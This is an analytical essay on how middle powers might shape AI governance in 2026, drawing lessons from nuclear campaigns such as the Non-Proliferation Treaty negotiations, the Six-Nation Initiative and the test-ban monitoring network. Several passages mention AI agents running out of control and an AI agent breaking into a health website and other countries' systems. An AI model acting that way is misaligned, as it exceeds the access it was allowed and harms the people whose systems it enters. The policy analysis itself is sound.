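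Non-nuclear states changed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during its negotiation. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and had no end date. Mexico, Sweden, India and others on the negotiating committee in Geneva objected. The next joint draft, in January 1968, included a promise to negotiate disarmament and an initial term of 25 years. The superpowers conceded these points because the treaty would have been useless without the signatures of countries that could build a bomb.

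### The Six-Nation Initiative

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked the nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and then to reduce their stocks. By October 1985 they had narrowed their request, asking Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to suspend tests for twelve months and offering to help check that both complied. In August 1986, at Ixtapa in Mexico, they added a technical plan in which their experts would help run temporary monitoring stations at the test sites, and seismic stations elsewhere would be used to detect hidden explosions.

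Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, before the six made their offer, and he welcomed help with monitoring. Reagan's administration doubted that outsiders could detect small Soviet explosions, but it also wanted to keep testing to maintain its warheads and develop new ones. The six could address the doubt about detection, but they had no answer to the administration's wish to keep testing. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt, and Moscow resumed testing in February 1987.

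Some monitoring stations were built, but not by the six governments. In July 1986 American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Sweden's effort was slower and more useful. In 1976 it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to form a group of seismologists, which ran international trials of data exchange from 1984 and designed much of the network that now monitors for nuclear tests. The network is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries.

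The last American test was in September 1992, just before Congress imposed a moratorium that the White House had opposed. Governments concluded a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but India, one of the six, refused to sign it, and it has never entered into force. The campaign therefore deserves little credit for the end of testing, but the technical work gave the nuclear powers a credible way to check a ban once they wanted one.

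### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The third campaign stopped trying to persuade the nuclear powers to take part. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, Austria, Mexico, South Africa and others led negotiations at the UN on a treaty to ban the weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

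The nuclear powers wanted to keep and modernise their arsenals, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave them no reason to stop. It entered into force in January 2021 without removing any warheads. Its supporters hoped mainly to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and they have had some success, as a few banks and pension funds have dropped companies that make them. But states that considered joining also came under pressure. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, and the American defence secretary then warned Stockholm that signing could damage military cooperation. In 2019 Sweden decided not to sign.

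A training cap agreed only by non-frontier states would have the same defect, since its members would be renouncing something they weren't doing.

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face all addressed it. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. He and Altman, who head two of the companies most likely to hold the power of AI, also asked governments to keep that power from ending up with one company or country. The leaders' statements examined earlier had mostly avoided this danger.

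Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the companies "because they are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later.

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies and partners a share in the benefits, the bargain Forethought recommends, but without any guarantee.

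China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticized major powers that seek "digital hegemony" and said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He urged governments to promote open-source models. These would help a developer in Nairobi who can't afford a subscription to an American model, but they would also make misuse harder to contain.

Neither government proposed a limit on development. The Council could not have imposed one on them, since each has a veto.

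### The summit in Washington

While the Council met, Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already held about eight hours of talks in New York, according to the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article from India. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said they were held within trade consultations. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two sides discussed how to warn each other about out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

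The summit produced two agreements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. In the White House version, the countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version has the same content but calls the dialogue an AI dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue covers AI in general.

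Neither text defines an incident. The White House document also leaves open which agencies will run the channel. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident would look like. An American developer that lost control of an agent for a weekend might not know whether it had to tell Beijing. Neither text requires anyone to tell the country whose systems the agent had entered.

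The day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who believes this has little reason to give up his lead for a cap. This matches the earlier game, where the front-runner's threshold rises with its confidence.

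China's public position is friendlier to other countries. On 28 September, when a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In 2025 Xi also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules and treat AI as a public good (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). India has stayed out of it because of mutual distrust with Beijing, according to The Tribune.

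These positions commit China to very little. Beijing risks nothing by praising the UN while Washington blocks any strong UN role, and China did not sign the Call for Control. According to the Tribune article, Beijing is content to hold the rhetorical high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". The Call's signatories could test China's position by asking whether it would accept inspection of its own data centres under a UN body.

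### Shenzhen and the weeks around it

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected that, after the next round of talks, the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would have a direct line for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the line was working yet.

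Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders there. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

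Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this rule. The Chinese readout mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The rule does go further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

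On 20 November, eight weeks after his remark about brakes, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin. The two governments confirmed that the next round of their AI dialogue would take place on 27 November (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026)), but neither appears to have published a result by the end of the month.

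Washington's tone has changed, but there is little sign that other governments caused it. NPR describes a president under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States and from midterm voters in both parties who oppose unlimited data-centre building. He replaced the White House's cyber director after the outages. Foreign leaders may have made the subject more respectable.

### Persuasion

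Ireland succeeded by asking little of the superpowers and repeatedly rewriting its request until neither had a reason to abstain. The closest equivalent in 2026 would be a rule on reporting incidents. Washington and Beijing both say they want warning of runaway agents and of attacks by criminals, so middle powers could ask them to warn any affected country too.

Governments have done this quickly before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. By September, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident might physically affect. Both superpowers signed it on the first day, and it entered into force a month later. A similar convention on AI incidents would have to cover intrusions by a developer's agents as well as physical harm. Under such a rule, Australia might have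 heard about the Medicare breach soon after OpenAI found it.

Persuasion is much less promising for superintelligence, because a cap would require the leading states to restrain themselves, whereas the Irish campaign asked the nuclear powers to stop others from joining them. The closest AI equivalent to Ireland's request is a rule that keeps dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states while the United States and China carry on. Middle powers could probably persuade both governments to accept that. It would reduce misuse, but middle powers would still face the danger that another state might come to dominate them.

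### Neutral verification

Trump's stated objection in September was to sharing American technology with China. An inspector from a third country could in principle address part of that objection by checking how a data centre uses its chips, so that no Chinese official has to enter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on American and Chinese inspectors, and each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Singapore might be acceptable to both countries, since it trades heavily with each and signed the Call for Control. Britain has more expertise than almost any other country, but it is too close to American intelligence for Beijing to consider it neutral.

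Nuclear tests were easier to monitor from abroad than AI training is. A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so Swedish seismologists could record Soviet tests without leaving Sweden. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellite images can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, but not whether it is training a model or in ordinary use, so neutral inspectors would have to be invited in.

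Chips are the exception, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are already home to the companies that know how many machines, processors and memory stacks they ship and to whom. These governments could agree on a common register of shipments now, before any treaty exists. The register would not show where chips were smuggled after delivery, and the companies would resist sharing commercial secrets. Washington might also object to a count of American chips that it did not control. But the seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 were also preparing for a treaty that the great powers did not yet want. Their network was ready twenty years later, though advocates of a cap don't think they have that long.

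Technical help of this kind is inexpensive and worth offering early. It can remove the excuse that nobody could check an agreement, which is what the six nations tried to do, but it can't make Washington and Beijing want one.

### Making refusal costly

The clearest nuclear precedent for a host making its demands hard to refuse came from inside the Soviet Union. A mass movement in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, opposed the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, and the republic's government closed it in August 1991. Moscow still had a test site in the Arctic but did not test there again before the Soviet Union dissolved. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had far more governments behind it, but it took away nothing the nuclear powers needed.

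The AI equivalents are the trade penalties and supply threats already described, and Washington has begun to weaken one of them. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also said he would penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States: "we're not going to allow that to happen". If he carries this out, governments abroad will have fewer American data centres to threaten with closure and less to offer in the exchange that Forethought recommends. The future of the Emirates' planned five-gigawatt campus would also be uncertain.

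Refusal may become politically harder for Washington at home before it does abroad. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992, after years of public campaigning. Foreign governments can add to the pressure by publishing evidence. Australia's parliamentary hearing put OpenAI's delay on the public record, and every government whose systems an American AI agent has entered could do the same. Publishing evidence is much safer than an embargo, because an ally is harder to punish for disclosing facts about an incident on its own soil than for withholding chips.

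It would probably do more to curb carelessness with AI than the ambition to own the first superintelligence. A voter who learns that an AI agent broke into a health website may want stricter containment but still be happy for the United States to get superintelligence first.

### A deal between two governments

The argument for letting Washington and Beijing settle the matter first is speed. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of stalled talks in larger forums. More than a hundred states signed soon afterwards. The United States and China have most of the compute for AI and nearly all the frontier developers, so a limit on them alone would cover most of the danger. Even if each signed out of fear of the other's superintelligence, the deal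 would also protect countries such as Kenya and Chile.

The speed of the 1963 negotiations also weakened the test ban treaty. The negotiators left out underground tests, which both superpowers wanted to continue, and testing went on for three more decades. France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused to sign.

The fear of a duopoly holds even if Washington and Beijing remain rivals. The Tribune warns that a dialogue that starts with strategic stability could end by setting rules for everyone else, and that the definitions of an "incident" and a "capability threshold" may be settled before other countries see them. Vladimir Putin also attended the Shenzhen meetings. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Sommet Trump-Xi-Poutine* (2026) reports that the three leaders signed a four-point declaration that does not mention Africa, although its points on fuel supplies and the International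 Criminal Court matter a great deal there. Some compared the meeting to the 1945 Yalta conference, though an anonymous South African official called that a little exaggerated.

The wider forums are also becoming more restricted. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States has reduced the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, and treats AI there mainly as a matter of innovation. Trump has not invited South Africa, which signed the Call for Control. In July, anonymous sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington saw the summit as a backdrop for another meeting with Xi (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

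The earlier payoffs can show when a bystander gains by accepting worse terms to get a cap sooner. Suppose that the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in each year without a cap, with the same payoffs and 15 percent risk of catastrophe as before. A deal between the two powers would take one year, and a treaty with many members would take four. The capped world under the treaty would be worth 0.5 to a bystander. The last column shows how much the capped world under the two-power deal must be worth for the bystander to prefer that deal. The numbers are only illustrative.

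| Bystander | Value of the race | Value of waiting for the wider treaty | Quick deal is better above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects spillovers (*W* = 0.2, *C* = 2) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Fears lost control (*W* = 0.2, *C* = 10) | −0.82 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Fears subordination (*W* = 1, *C* = 2) | −0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

A state that mainly fears losing control should accept quite bad terms to get a cap three years earlier, but one that expects the winner of the AI race to treat it well should hold out for a treaty almost as good as the one it wants.

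The third row is the difficult one, because a cap that two governments can lift by themselves may only postpone the bystander's subordination. If they lift it when they become able to control a superintelligence, and one of them then wins, the bystander ends up with nothing. On these numbers, the quick deal is no longer worthwhile if the bystander thinks the chance of that outcome is above about 43 percent, assuming the wider treaty would prevent it. A government in this position should care more about who can lift the cap than about who negotiated it.

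All of this assumes the deal would contain a cap. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced limits training. An incident line and an exchange of testing methods might lead to a limit, as contacts between scientists helped prepare the test ban. They might also reassure both governments enough to continue without one. Bessent has said that the two countries will keep competing and that American laboratories need to keep their lead.

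The Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968 are the best reason to think that a draft by two powers need not be the final text. Non-nuclear states were able to improve the treaty because it needed their signatures. A cap would need the cooperation of the states that make chips and chip-making machines, and of those that host large data centres. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Emirates could therefore ask for changes before they agreed to open their factories and sites to inspection. Kenya and Moldova have no such leverage, and would depend on whether those five asked for changes on behalf of other states.
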